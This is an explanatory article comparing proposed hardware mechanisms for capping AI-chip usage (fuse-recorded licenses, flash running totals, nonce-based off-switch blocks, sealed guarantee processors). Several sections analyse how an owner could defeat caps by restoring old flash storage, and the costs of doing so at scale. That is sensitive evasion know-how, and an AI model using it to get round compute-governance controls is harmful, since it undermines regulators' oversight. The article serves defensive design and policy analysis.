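Keshavarzi and colleagues also give a recovery method that needs neither trusted counters nor durable storage, but it works only if either machines do not crash too often or enough of them never crash. They show that simply asking the other machines and accepting the most recent answer is unsafe, and they found errors in some earlier published methods.

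## How would a usage cap on an AI chip keep count?

A phone can store every change to its count of failed passcodes because that count changes only a few times a day. An AI chip's usage meter changes far too often for that. The published designs for usage caps therefore store something that changes less often than the meter, and one of them stores no count.

| Design | What must survive a power cut | Where it would be | After a restart |
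|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | Number of the last license used | Spare fuses or other protected memory | No allowance until the chip accepts a new license |
| Stored running total | Total work done so far | Flash memory, saved at intervals | The old balance, exact or rounded down |
| Off-switch blocks | No count, only a fixed public key | Built into the circuit | No allowance until the blocks receive new licenses |
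| Guarantee processor | Secret keys and any running total | Memory inside a tamper-resistant enclosure | Depends on the memory inside |

### Recording which licenses a chip has used

In early 2024, two American research organizations, CNAS and RAND, proposed that AI chips should run only with a current license. RAND's proposal appeared in a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Petrie then worked out the simplest version that a firmware update might add to chips already in use.

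A license contains the chip's ID *d*, a license number *n* and an allowance of *c* clock cycles. The chip stores *L*, the highest license number it has used so far, in non-volatile memory, and *A*, the allowance it has left, in working memory.

When the chip starts, it first checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its storage for a license. It accepts one only if *d* is its own ID, *n* is greater than *L*, *c* is a sensible amount (not negative, for example) and the regulator's signature is valid. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot swap in another key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. Once a license passes, the chip makes two changes in order,

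L ← n, then A ← A + c,

and starts work. *A* falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing until somebody supplies one. Ideally the owner could load several licenses in advance, so that a long job would not stop partway.

The chip records the license before it grants the allowance, much as Apple's security chip counts a passcode attempt before checking it. If the power fails between the two steps, the owner loses a license but cannot use it twice.

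Keeping only the highest number makes the record very small. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same rule, with license numbers that start at zero and go up by one. The rule also forces the owner to use licenses in order, because the chip rejects number 8 once it has accepted number 9.

The chip keeps *L* but loses *A* when the power goes off. The license in Petrie's example lasts about eleven and a half days. If the chip restarts after one day, the remaining ten and a half days are lost, and the chip won't work again until it gets a license with a higher number. Petrie accepts this loss because saving *A* would require memory that only the chip can rewrite. Fuses can hold *L* because it only increases.

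Petrie suggests using spare bits in the chip's existing fuse memory, and guesses there are tens or hundreds of them. At one fuse per license, 100 spare fuses would cover one license every 18 days for five years, but each restart also uses up a fuse. Petrie proposes putting more cycles in each license. However, a chip with a larger license can run longer after a regulator decides to stop it, and it wastes more of the license each time it restarts. O'Gara and colleagues list the right amount per license as an open research question.

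These licenses carry no date, so an owner could save them up and keep running the chip after a regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which would let a license expire on a given day. The clock would be another part that has to keep working while the chip is off, so it would need its own power supply. It would also need protection against an owner who tried to slow it down.

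Petrie favors counting clock cycles partly because AI chips probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare for signs of tampering. If the readings disagreed, the chip could discard the rest of its allowance. The firmware also has to compare the meter with the allowance often enough, and Petrie recommends tying that check to an operation that the chip performs constantly and the owner cannot easily turn off.

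### Saving a running total

Data center operators would probably prefer a chip that retains its usage balance through a restart, which requires the chip to save a total. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In all of them, the chip keeps the fast count in SRAM, a kind of working memory, and copies it to flash.

A fast meter can save only at intervals, and O'Gara and colleagues give once an hour as an example. Wear is then no great problem. Hourly saves for five years come to

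5 × 365 × 24 = 43,800 writes,

less than half of the 100,000 that Parno and colleagues reported for the memory in a PC's security chip.

A power cut erases the count of any cycles run since the last save. At a billion cycles a second, a cut just before the hourly save would erase 3.6 trillion cycles from the record. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect deliberately timed power cuts. They propose adding a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge. When the supply fails, the capacitor keeps the circuit running just long enough to copy the current count from SRAM to flash.

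A chip without a capacitor could round its total up at every start. Write *T* for the last saved total and *D* for the most work the chip can do between two saves. At each start the chip sets

T ← T + D.

If the chip adds a full save interval to its last saved count after each restart, the true total can't be higher than the new count, so the owner never gains by cutting the power. An honest owner loses a little of the allowance, because the chip may count work it didn't do. With hourly saves and one restart a week, the overcount is at most 52 hours a year, or about 0.6 percent of the time.

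Either way, the design is only as secure as the flash that holds *T*. O'Gara and colleagues want memory that only one trusted component on the chip can read or write. They think the storage many chips already have for configuration settings comes close, although a meter would rewrite it more often and need stricter protection. One option they mention is ordinary flash in a sealed enclosure, with a filter on its power supply so that nobody can cause errors by disturbing the voltage.

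A chip could also combine the two designs. Fuses would record each license as the chip activates it, and flash would hold the balance of the current one. An error in the flash would affect one license at most, provided the chip also checked that the balance was no larger than that license allowed.

### Starting from zero every time

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that avoids the stored count. It uses thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*, each with its own meter and its own control over part of the chip. The earlier firmware design depended on a few security features that an attacker might defeat one at a time.

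Each block works as a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless somebody keeps renewing permission. A chip that stops by default doesn't need an off signal, which Petrie argues would be unreliable because a stolen chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

When the power comes on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block then requests a license tied to its own nonce, much as Petrie had suggested for whole chips without safe memory. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces and pass them to the owner, who sends them to the authorizer (the regulator or other body that permits use). When a block receives a valid license, it adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that operation.

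The operation can be simple, such as doing some of the chip's additions, or routing data by sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. One faulty part is enough to spoil the computation, so an owner would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. The circuits that carry nonces and licenses need much less protection, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted.

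A block can lose its nonce and allowance when the power is cut. It only needs to keep the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the pattern of the circuit. The key isn't secret, so reading it out wouldn't help an attacker.

This works only if nonces never repeat, since an old license would fit a repeated nonce. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, which have 2^128 possible values. If authorizers had already issued 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matched an old one would be

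36 × 10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 10^−25.

The inputs that Petrie lists for the 36 trillion multiply to only 3.65 trillion, which makes a repeat even less likely.

Most of a block is the circuit for checking signatures. A published design needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors each that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator can take as few as 70. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

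10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

of them, and Petrie takes the share of the chip's area to be about the same. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that it takes extra circuitry to stop a chip from leaking information through its power use and to detect induced errors. But even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 percent of the chip, and a designer could use fewer.

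The larger drawback is for the operator, because every restart resets every block to zero and the chip can't work until a full set of new licenses arrives. Petrie puts the nonces at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte of random-looking data each time it renewed its licenses. Operators that keep their machines off the internet for security may object, because they would have trouble telling whether that data concealed anything else. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop work at once, and emergency delivery by satellite or physical storage device. But a long license doesn't help a chip that loses power during the outage, because the chip loses its allowance too.

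Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that one flaw would not unlock them all. Some of the alternatives do need lasting memory. One replaces the random number with a count of licenses used, joined to the block's ID, because outsiders find it hard to verify that a random number generator is sound. It burns one antifuse per license. Daily licenses for five years take 1,825 antifuses, or about 2,000 with a margin, far more than the spare bits Petrie hoped to find on existing chips. A chip with 1,000 such blocks would need two million. Writing an antifuse also takes a higher voltage than the rest of the block uses, and several blocks would probably share one supply.

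Another kind guards against quantum computers, which might one day forge the signatures. It shares a 256-bit secret key with the authorizer and stores its copy in antifuses.

The most unusual kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives the block 10,000 secret bits and the authorizer a copy. The block asks for 50 of them, chosen at random, and a license is simply the right 50 values. Anyone who sees the license learns those bits, so each renewal or restart uses up some of the secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years, enough for monthly renewals and some restarts. These reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half. An attacker would then know about 25 of any 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which takes up to

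2^25 ≈ 34 million guesses.

If the block allows one guess a second, guessing would take about a year. This is the same defense as the iPhone's slow passcode check, and it would weaken sooner on a chip that restarted often.

### A supervising processor in a sealed box

The designs so far put the meter on the AI chip. In a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, a second processor keeps count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. CNAS had earlier sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip.

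The guarantee processor could require a license with an end date. In Petrie and colleagues' design, it could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Both rules depend on the date, so *Part II*, the technical volume of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), lists a reliable clock among the processor's requirements, along with a secure source of random numbers.

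A usage cap could also limit the computing that goes into one AI model. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a total for each chip would not show how much went into any one model. Petrie and colleagues would have each device attach a signed record, called a receipt, to each intermediate result, stating the computing behind it. When a chip combined results from other chips, its guarantee processor would work out the combined total without counting the same work twice, and block any operation that would take the model over the limit.

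Receipts could also help a developer prove that it had not trained a model above the limit. The developer would show receipts for everything its data centers had done. Together, the receipts would have to account for the chips' full capacity, including time spent idle or switched off, so that a missing receipt would leave a gap in the total.

The memory inside the enclosure determines what happens to a chip's own running total in a power cut. The total would still need a capacitor or rounding up, as on an unsealed chip, but an owner would have to get through the enclosure to reach the total.

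The enclosure therefore has to protect its contents while the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside it to run the tamper sensors during restarts, shipping and storage. An alternative is a *physically unclonable function*, which turns measurements of a physical object into a secret key. Here the object would be the enclosure, for instance a mesh of fine wires in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer work out the key that decrypts its data. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip unless active sensors back it up.

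An enclosure that detects an intrusion would erase its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler, *tamper-evident* enclosure, which only shows that somebody has opened it, is enough for verifying past use if inspectors can visit. A usage cap needs an enclosure that disables the chip, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break open a tamper-evident one and keep using the chip.

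The guarantee processor does not have to be part of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider putting it in the network card that links a chip to the rest of the cluster, in the module that manages the server, or in a device that plugs into a spare slot. These options are easier to add to existing machines, but also easier for an owner to disconnect. In their most robust design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor, so its measurements do not depend on what the accelerator reports. It could also check the accelerator's work by repeating a sample of it. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could check one of them.

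One flexHEG prototype exists, and it takes high-resolution readings of power use. Petrie and Aarne value power readings because they are hard to fake without altering the hardware and could confirm another meter's readings. A meter could use such data, but a cap would also need a stored count and a way to halt the chip.

Ansari points out two weaknesses of the enclosed design. Everything depends on a single processor, and nobody has published an answer to how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through that processor.

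### What present chips already have

RAND's proposal builds on existing counters. According to Ansari's account of it, the H100 already tracks floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts), instructions, memory accesses and power use. It also tracks traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and over PCIe, the general-purpose connection to the rest of the computer. Additional logic would compare these counts with a maximum set by the license. In RAND's version, a chip whose license has run out drops to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping. RAND likens this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features.

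Counts of different activities on a chip can show what kind of work it is doing. In O'Gara and colleagues' summary of RAND's table, heavy use of the floating-point units indicates high-accuracy matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI. Traffic between chips indicates that a job is running on many of them at once. PCIe traffic can come from loading training data or saving copies of a model. A regulator could in principle cap one of these activities without limiting the others, which a simple count of clock cycles does not allow.

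Users can reset today's counters at will, but O'Gara and colleagues say a secure meter should reset only on permitted occasions, such as when a license renews. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware interfaces give access to them. They would also only do the counting, so the chip would still need somewhere to keep the count or the license number when the power is off.

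Little is public about that part of the chip. Petrie infers that the H100 has some protected non-volatile memory because, according to Nvidia's product brief, a component called the CEC provides firmware rollback protection. But the brief describes the CEC as a device that examines the GPU's firmware from outside. The protected memory may therefore be in the CEC and not in the processor that would run a meter. If so, the processor would need a secure connection to the CEC.

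Ansari's account of RAND's paper adds that Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 during manufacture and that the chip can attest to its state. This confirms that the chip has fuses, but not that any are free to record licenses.

Processing power is less of a problem for a firmware meter. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for managing the chip. Some of them power a system processor with access to everything on the chip. These processors could probably check licenses and read counters.

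### How close the designs are to working

In April 2026 Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put on-chip metering, built-in off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing on the third step, "requires R&D". The ratings were based on published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view when sources disagreed.

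Petrie had been much more hopeful about firmware. The 2024 paper estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and reaching chips in use perhaps a year. Two years later, Ansari found no working example of on-chip metering. This doesn't show that the design is hard to build, because chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Outside researchers therefore can't try the design on a current accelerator without the manufacturer's help, and they can't inspect the storage it would depend on either.

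New hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add new circuits to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which gives

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the least and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the most

before chips with the new circuits displaced the rest. The CNAS estimate that Ansari cites is similar, at 18 months to four years of development and a further four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, to catch the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Integrated circuits could not meet that date on their own figures, which is a large part of the case for firmware and add-on devices.

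Ansari suggests starting with adapted counters for domestic rules where data center operators cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements, where the chip's owner may be a hostile government.

Location checks, the subject of the Chip Security Act, are closer to use than usage caps. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", one step ahead of metering. The chip has to store a key that never changes, but it doesn't have to keep a record of what it has done. A manufacturer could therefore add location checks to every chip it sells without building the protected, changeable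 memory that a usage cap would need.

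## Which of the proposed caps would restored storage defeat?

Restoring old storage defeats a usage cap only if the chip reads its record of use from memory that the owner can rewrite. The published designs put that record in different places, and one kind keeps no record. Ansari found no working prototypes to test, so any judgment has to rely on the designers' descriptions and on arithmetic.

| Where the record is | Does restoring old storage defeat the cap? | Main condition or cost |
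|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash | Yes | An expiry date would limit the gain |
| Fuses for license numbers, ordinary flash for the balance | Yes, by refilling the current license | Each saved balance would need its own number in fuses |
| Flash in a protected component or enclosure | Not unless the owner gets past the protection | The protection has to last as long as the chip |
| Fuses only | No | Existing chips may have few to spare |
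| No stored count | No | The chip needs new licenses after every restart |

### Ordinary flash

Petrie's firmware paper warns against recording used licenses in standard flash memory, where even a signature "would not protect against replay attacks". That design is the true parallel to the iPhone 5c, whose processor also had nothing to check a restored count against.

The owner's gain from restoring an old copy of the flash depends on which number the flash holds. If it holds the number of the last license used, the old copy makes a spent license valid again, with its whole allowance. Petrie notes that an owner who could keep reusing one license could use the chip indefinitely. If the flash holds a running total of work done, the owner regains the allowance used since the copy was made.

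Each restore would give the attacker much more than it did on the phone. Skorobogatov got six passcode guesses from each one, while an owner who rolled back the license record in Petrie's example would get about a week of use from a current chip. But the phone's attacker could stop once he had the passcode, whereas the owner of a capped chip would have to keep restoring the record for as long as the chip was in use.

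The protections against badly timed power cuts do little against this. A capacitor makes sure that the last saved total is accurate, but an owner can copy an accurate total as easily as an inaccurate one. Rounding up has a small effect. If the chip adds *D* to its total at every start, then restoring an old total lowers the count by

T_now − T_old − D.

With hourly saves, a copy that is one week old takes 167 hours off the total instead of 168.

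Using fuses for the license numbers does not protect a balance kept in ordinary flash. The fuses prevent the owner from activating an old license again, but the current license is still valid, and the owner can refill its balance by restoring an old copy of the flash. The chip can check that the balance is no larger than the license allows, which limits each restore to one license's worth of work. This check does not limit the number of restores, so the owner could run the chip on a single license indefinitely.

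Storing copies of the count on other machines in the same data center would not help either. ROTE, the system in which servers keep counts for one another, assumes that an attacker controls only some of the servers. A data center's owner controls all of them and could reset them together, so a count stored outside the chip has to be kept by someone the owner does not control.

### What an expiry date changes

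An expiry date would limit the damage from a rollback without protecting the count itself. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents after their release, proposes signed licenses that each cover one model and set a usage budget, β, and an expiry date. The accelerator meters every inference, or run of the model, against β offline. Renewing the license is slower and happens online.

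Whether an owner could roll back such a budget depends on where the accelerator stores the amount already spent. In ordinary flash, an old copy would refill the budget, but only until the license expired. If the license lasts *W* seconds and the chip can do *s* units of work a second, the owner can get at most

W × s

units from it, however often the old copy goes back.

Suppose Petrie's license for 10^15 clock cycles also expired after 30 days. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second could complete about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles in that time, so rollback would multiply the allowance by 4.4 at most. If the license allowed as many cycles as the chip could complete in 30 days, rollback would give the owner no extra cycles.

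The chip then needs a protected clock, which O'Gara and colleagues class as a form of monotonic counter. An owner who could set the clock back could reuse an expired license.

### Flash that the owner cannot reach

A count in flash is safe from storage rollback if the owner can't write to that flash, because restoring every other memory chip on the board wouldn't change the count. Newer iPhones protect their passcode counts this way, and an AI chip could do the same with memory reserved for one trusted component or with flexHEG's sealed enclosure.

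Encryption alone would not prevent a rollback. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for such a system. One is confidential storage, so that nobody can get around the rules by scanning the device for its data or falsify its reports with a stolen key. The list does not mention freshness, the assurance that stored data is the latest version. A count inside the enclosure doesn't need that as a separate requirement, because the owner can't put an old copy back. But if a designer stored some of the records on an ordinary disk outside, the owner could restore an old copy of that disk, encrypted or not, unless a counter inside the enclosure exposed the change.

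The cap is then as strong as the barrier around the memory, and nobody has established how strong that barrier would be on an AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest existing counters and protected memories, because a usage cap would give attackers more reason to target them.

An enclosure has to let heat out without leaving a way in. Much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and small controllers that use very little power. One version of the H100 card uses up to 350 watts and relies on air blown through the server for cooling (NVIDIA, 2022). O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a sealed box makes faulty machines harder to repair, and that even rare false alarms would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. The disruption would be worse if each alarm permanently disabled a chip, which an enclosure for a usage cap may have to do.

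Petrie and colleagues consider putting several AI chips in one enclosure with a single guarantee processor. This would need fewer barriers, but an owner who got through one could reach the counts for every chip inside.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than completely tamper-proof. For a cap with a stored count, refusing to issue more licenses would be a weak penalty for tampering, because an owner who has opened the enclosure and can restore the count doesn't need another license. Tamper evidence would still deter a company with other things to lose, such as its right to buy more chips, but not a smuggler whose chips inspectors never see.

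Some protected memories erase themselves when they detect tampering. This keeps a secret key safe, but erasing a running total could help the attacker, because a chip with a total of zero appears to have done no work. The chip would therefore have to treat a missing total as a used-up allowance and refuse to run. This is a practical concern, since reinstalling the supporting software for Intel's SGX deleted all of its counters.

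A firmware update cannot add an enclosure or a new kind of memory. Petrie and Aarne write that firmware and software changes are quick to deploy but "rely on the limited hardware security that is already on devices". If a chip already has protected, rewritable memory with enough free space, an update could store a running total there. Otherwise the update would have to count licenses in fuses or do without a stored count.

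### License numbers in fuses

Restoring old storage cannot undo a burned fuse. If the chip burns fuses to record the highest license number it has used, the owner gains nothing by copying and restoring everything else. The license files can be in ordinary flash, because restoring an old copy brings back only licenses that the chip will reject.

The difficulty is the number of fuses. At a clock speed *f*, Petrie's example license lasts

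t = 10^15 / f.

NVIDIA lists the same card's base speed as 1.125 billion cycles a second and its boost speed as 1.755 billion. The table shows how long the license would last on a chip running continuously and how many licenses the chip would use in five years.

| Clock speed | Length of one license | Licenses in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.125 GHz (base) | 10.3 days | about 177 |
| 1.7 GHz | 6.8 days | about 268 |
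| 1.755 GHz (boost) | 6.6 days | about 277 |

At one fuse per license, the chip would need roughly 180 to 280 fuses. If Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds of spare bits is right, the example license would fit on only some existing chips. Daily licenses would need 1,825 fuses, which would almost certainly not fit. Over the roughly three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an accelerator, a chip running at 1.7 GHz would need about 160 fuses.

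A hundred fuses can record at most a hundred licenses, whatever code the designer uses to number them. Every time the chip records a new license, the pattern of burned fuses has to change, and the only possible change is to burn at least one more.

Larger licenses, Petrie's remedy, save fuses but weaken the regulator's control. On a chip that runs without interruption for five years, the number of fuses *N* and the length of each license *L* are related by

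N × L = 1,825 days.

With 50 spare fuses, each license has to last about 36 days, and with 20, about three months. *L* is also the longest a chip can keep running after the regulator withdraws approval, if the owner has no other licenses saved up. With only 20 fuses per chip, a regulator could not stop dangerous work within a week.

Longer licenses don't reduce the number of fuses that restarts use up. Restarting once a week uses about 260 fuses in five years, even if each license would have lasted a year. For a chip that restarts often, fewer restarts would save more fuses than longer licenses would.

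Once a chip has burned its last fuse, it cannot record another license. It could reject all new licenses and eventually stop working, or accept them without a record, leaving the cap unenforced. A regulator would want the chip to reject them, but an owner who had paid tens of thousands of dollars for it would want it to keep working. The designer therefore has to choose between the two before the chip is sold and tell buyers how many licenses and restarts they can expect.

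New chips could include enough antifuses for daily licenses, as one of the off-switch blocks in Petrie's later paper does. Petrie cautions that writing to antifuses requires an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might be able to disable. Restoring old storage would still fail against these designs, because the owner cannot change a written bit back.

### No stored count

The main off-switch design in Petrie's later paper has no stored count to restore. Restoring every memory chip on the board wouldn't affect the security blocks, because they start from zero and don't read their allowance from those chips. Saved licenses wouldn't help the owner either, since they were issued for old nonces.

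The remaining risk is a repeated nonce, and it is even smaller than Petrie's estimate of about 10^−25. The inputs for the number of past licenses are 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licenses per block per day, and five years:

10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12.

The paper's total of 36 trillion would fit 10,000 blocks per chip, a number that it uses elsewhere. With the corrected total, the chance of a match is

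3.65 × 10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 10^−26.

Even if an owner had all one billion blocks and a copy of every past license, and each block produced a new nonce every second, the first match would take about three billion years on average. It would unlock one block for the length of one license. This assumes that the nonces are random, which depends on the circuit that generates them, not on storage.

Other versions of the block do store something permanently, such as a secret key or a set of 10,000 secret bits. The manufacturer writes these values once and they never change, so restoring an old copy has no effect.

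The firmware fallback in Petrie's earlier paper, which requests a fresh authorization at every start, would give similar protection. Even a chip with only ordinary flash can therefore have a cap that its owner cannot roll back.

PlayReady, Microsoft's commercial system for controlling the playback of films and other media, already uses the same principle for temporary licenses, which the player holds only in working memory. Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that the player puts a random identifier, or nonce, in every license request and rejects a temporary license if the identifier in it doesn't match. This is meant to stop an attacker from replaying one temporary license for unlimited viewing. PlayReady shows that license servers can handle nonces in routine use, but not that the method would withstand an owner who attacks the chip itself.

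This approach would have been harder to use on the iPhone 5c. A phone that lost its count of failed guesses would have had to either restart the count at zero, giving a thief more guesses, or stay locked until a server replied, locking out any owner without a signal. An AI chip can lose its record safely because it starts with no allowance and does nothing until it receives a license. A chip in a data center can usually request one over its network connection.

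### Depending on the issuer

Without a stored count, every restart depends on the authorizer, because nobody can prepare a license for a nonce that does not exist yet. With numbered licenses, an owner can load a supply in advance and restart at any time. Petrie suggests that even operators of machines kept off the internet could do this by emailing the regulator their chips' ID numbers.

The authorizer would also have a lot of work to do. The inputs to Petrie's calculation imply

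10^3 × 10^6 × 2 = 2 billion licenses a day,

or about 23,000 signatures a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip it would be 230,000 a second. Computers can produce signatures at that rate, but the authorizer would have to keep its private key on systems that are always busy and always connected. A regulator who issued a few hundred licenses over the life of each chip could keep the key offline most of the time.

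Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Losing the keys would eventually stop the chips under any licensing scheme, but chips with stored licenses could continue until their supply ran out, while chips without them would stop at the next restart.

The dependence also gives the authorizer power over the owner. Ansari considers the main objection to remotely disabling chips to be political, because many states would not accept a single foreign authority that could switch off their hardware. One response is to divide the authority. Petrie suggests that a license might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of an approved group. If every member has to sign, one regulator that is offline or unwilling can stop a data center from restarting after a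 power cut, whereas a two-thirds rule lets the others authorize the restart.

### The cost of keeping an unused balance

Much of the exposure to rollback comes from letting the owner keep an unused allowance when the power goes off, as a convenience. Petrie's minimal design drops this feature, so the only record it still needs is one that fuses can hold.

If restarts come at random times, the owner loses half a license on average at each one. That is 3.4 days of running for the example license at 1.7 GHz, and 12 hours for a daily license. Shorter licenses therefore reduce the loss, but they quickly use up the fuses on a chip that counts licenses in fuses. On a chip that relies on nonces, they only require more communication with the authorizer.

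The loss also matters more for some policies than others. Petrie aimed to enable or disable whole chips, not to set fine limits on their use. An approved owner who loses half a license can ask for another, which takes some administration. But if the license is part of a fixed quota, such as a total amount of computing for the year, the owner has lost something of value and will want it replaced.

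A regulator would find it hard to fairly replace what an owner loses in a power cut, because a chip that saves no balance has no record of how much was left. An owner could use nearly all of a license, switch the chip off, and claim that the power had failed on the first day. If the regulator believed such claims, the owner could exceed the quota without touching the chip's storage. To enforce a firm total, the regulator has to refuse refunds or require chips that save their balance securely.

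The research on state continuity suggests a way to save the balance without much protected memory. The chip could keep signed, numbered balances in ordinary flash and record only the current number in fuses. But every save needs a new number, so hourly saves would burn 43,800 fuses in five years.

A chip with a capacitor could avoid most of that by saving its balance only when the power fails. It would then burn one fuse per restart, plus one for each new license. A chip that restarted monthly and used month-long licenses would need about 120 fuses in five years, compared with about 60 if it discarded its balance at each restart and began a new license. If the save failed, the owner would lose the balance, but no older copy would become valid. The chip would also need a signing key that the owner could not read. The manufacturer could not add the capacitor through a firmware update.

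## What does the comparison with the phone leave out?

Restoring an old record would defeat a badly designed usage cap for the same reason it defeated the iPhone 5c. But the owner of a capped chip would have a different goal than the FBI had with the phone, might have far more money, and would normally depend on a regulator for licenses. Some of these differences make a cap harder to defeat than the phone's limit on passcode guesses, and others make it easier.

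### One passcode or a license every week

Finding the passcode ends an attack on a phone. The phone opens, and its count of wrong guesses no longer matters. Skorobogatov needed at most 1,667 restores to try every four-digit code. The owner of a capped chip has to defeat the cap again whenever a license runs out. Suppose the chip records used licenses in ordinary flash, and each license lasts 6.8 days, like Petrie's example at a typical clock speed. Running one chip all year then takes about

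365 / 6.8 ≈ 54 restores.

One chip is of little use for training a large model. The off-switch in Petrie's paper is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. That many chips would need about 540,000 restores a year, or roughly one a minute. This is more than 300 times the number needed in the worst case for a phone with a four-digit code.

Over the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume, each chip needs about 160 restores, a tenth of the phone's worst case. Wear would also be less of a problem, because flash like the phone's can survive a few thousand rewrites. The burden on the owner comes almost entirely from the number of chips.

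The number of restores an attacker needs also depends on the length of the license. For 10,000 chips, monthly licenses would require 120,000 restores a year, and daily licenses 3.65 million. A regulator who issues longer licenses to reduce paperwork therefore also reduces the work of evading them.

The contrast with the phone is weaker for a developer who wants to train only one model. Like a passcode, a trained model keeps its value after the attack is over. It is a set of numbers that people can copy, and Ansari notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. If training took 90 days on 10,000 chips, the developer would need about 130,000 restores and could then stop. A company that sold computing time from the same chips would have to keep performing restores for years.

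Partial success is also worth more with chips. An attacker who gives up halfway through a list of passcodes may have gained nothing, while an owner who rolls back half of 10,000 chips can use 5,000 of them beyond the cap. But a regulator can tolerate small failures, because an owner who evades the cap on a few dozen chips still can't train a frontier model on them, whereas a thief who opens one phone gets all its data.

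The passage of time helps the regulator more than it helped Apple. The data on a seized phone can stay useful for years, and Apple could not improve the hardware of a phone the FBI already had. AI chips lose value as faster ones replace them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that product generations may be about two years apart, and if each one fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds that licensing can force owners to keep their chips updated. This works on owners who still need new licenses, but an owner who can already reuse an old one has no reason to update.

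### The cost of repeating the attack

The need for 540,000 restores protects a cap only if each restore is expensive. A rough formula for the cost of evading a cap on *N* chips is

total cost = F + N × (a + m × r),

where *F* is the cost of working out the attack on one model of chip, *a* is the cost of getting access to each chip's storage, *r* is the cost of one restore, and *m* is the number of restores each chip needs.

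For Skorobogatov, *F* was four months of work and less than $100 in parts. An attacker with only one phone to open has to recover all of that from a single success, but an attacker with 10,000 identical chips can spread it over all of them, and the total then depends mainly on *a* and *r*.

Petrie's firmware paper ranks scalable attacks, which an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, as the main danger. Attacks that need delicate hardware changes or expensive equipment are a smaller concern because many owners could not carry them out. Similarly, Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, holds that defeating the mechanism must be extremely costly and that the cost should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

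Rohlf gives an example from each end of the range. If every chip has the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it can use it on all of them, so *a* and *r* are close to zero. If each chip has its own secret key, and extracting the key takes custom equipment, then *a* is large and the attacker incurs it for every chip.

Storage rollback falls between these. The owner doesn't need to extract a key, and what they learn about one chip applies to every other chip of the same design. But they need to access each chip's stored record again for every license. Nobody has published a measurement of what this would cost on an AI chip. The figure of 540,000 is a count of repetitions and does not show that the attack would be too expensive.

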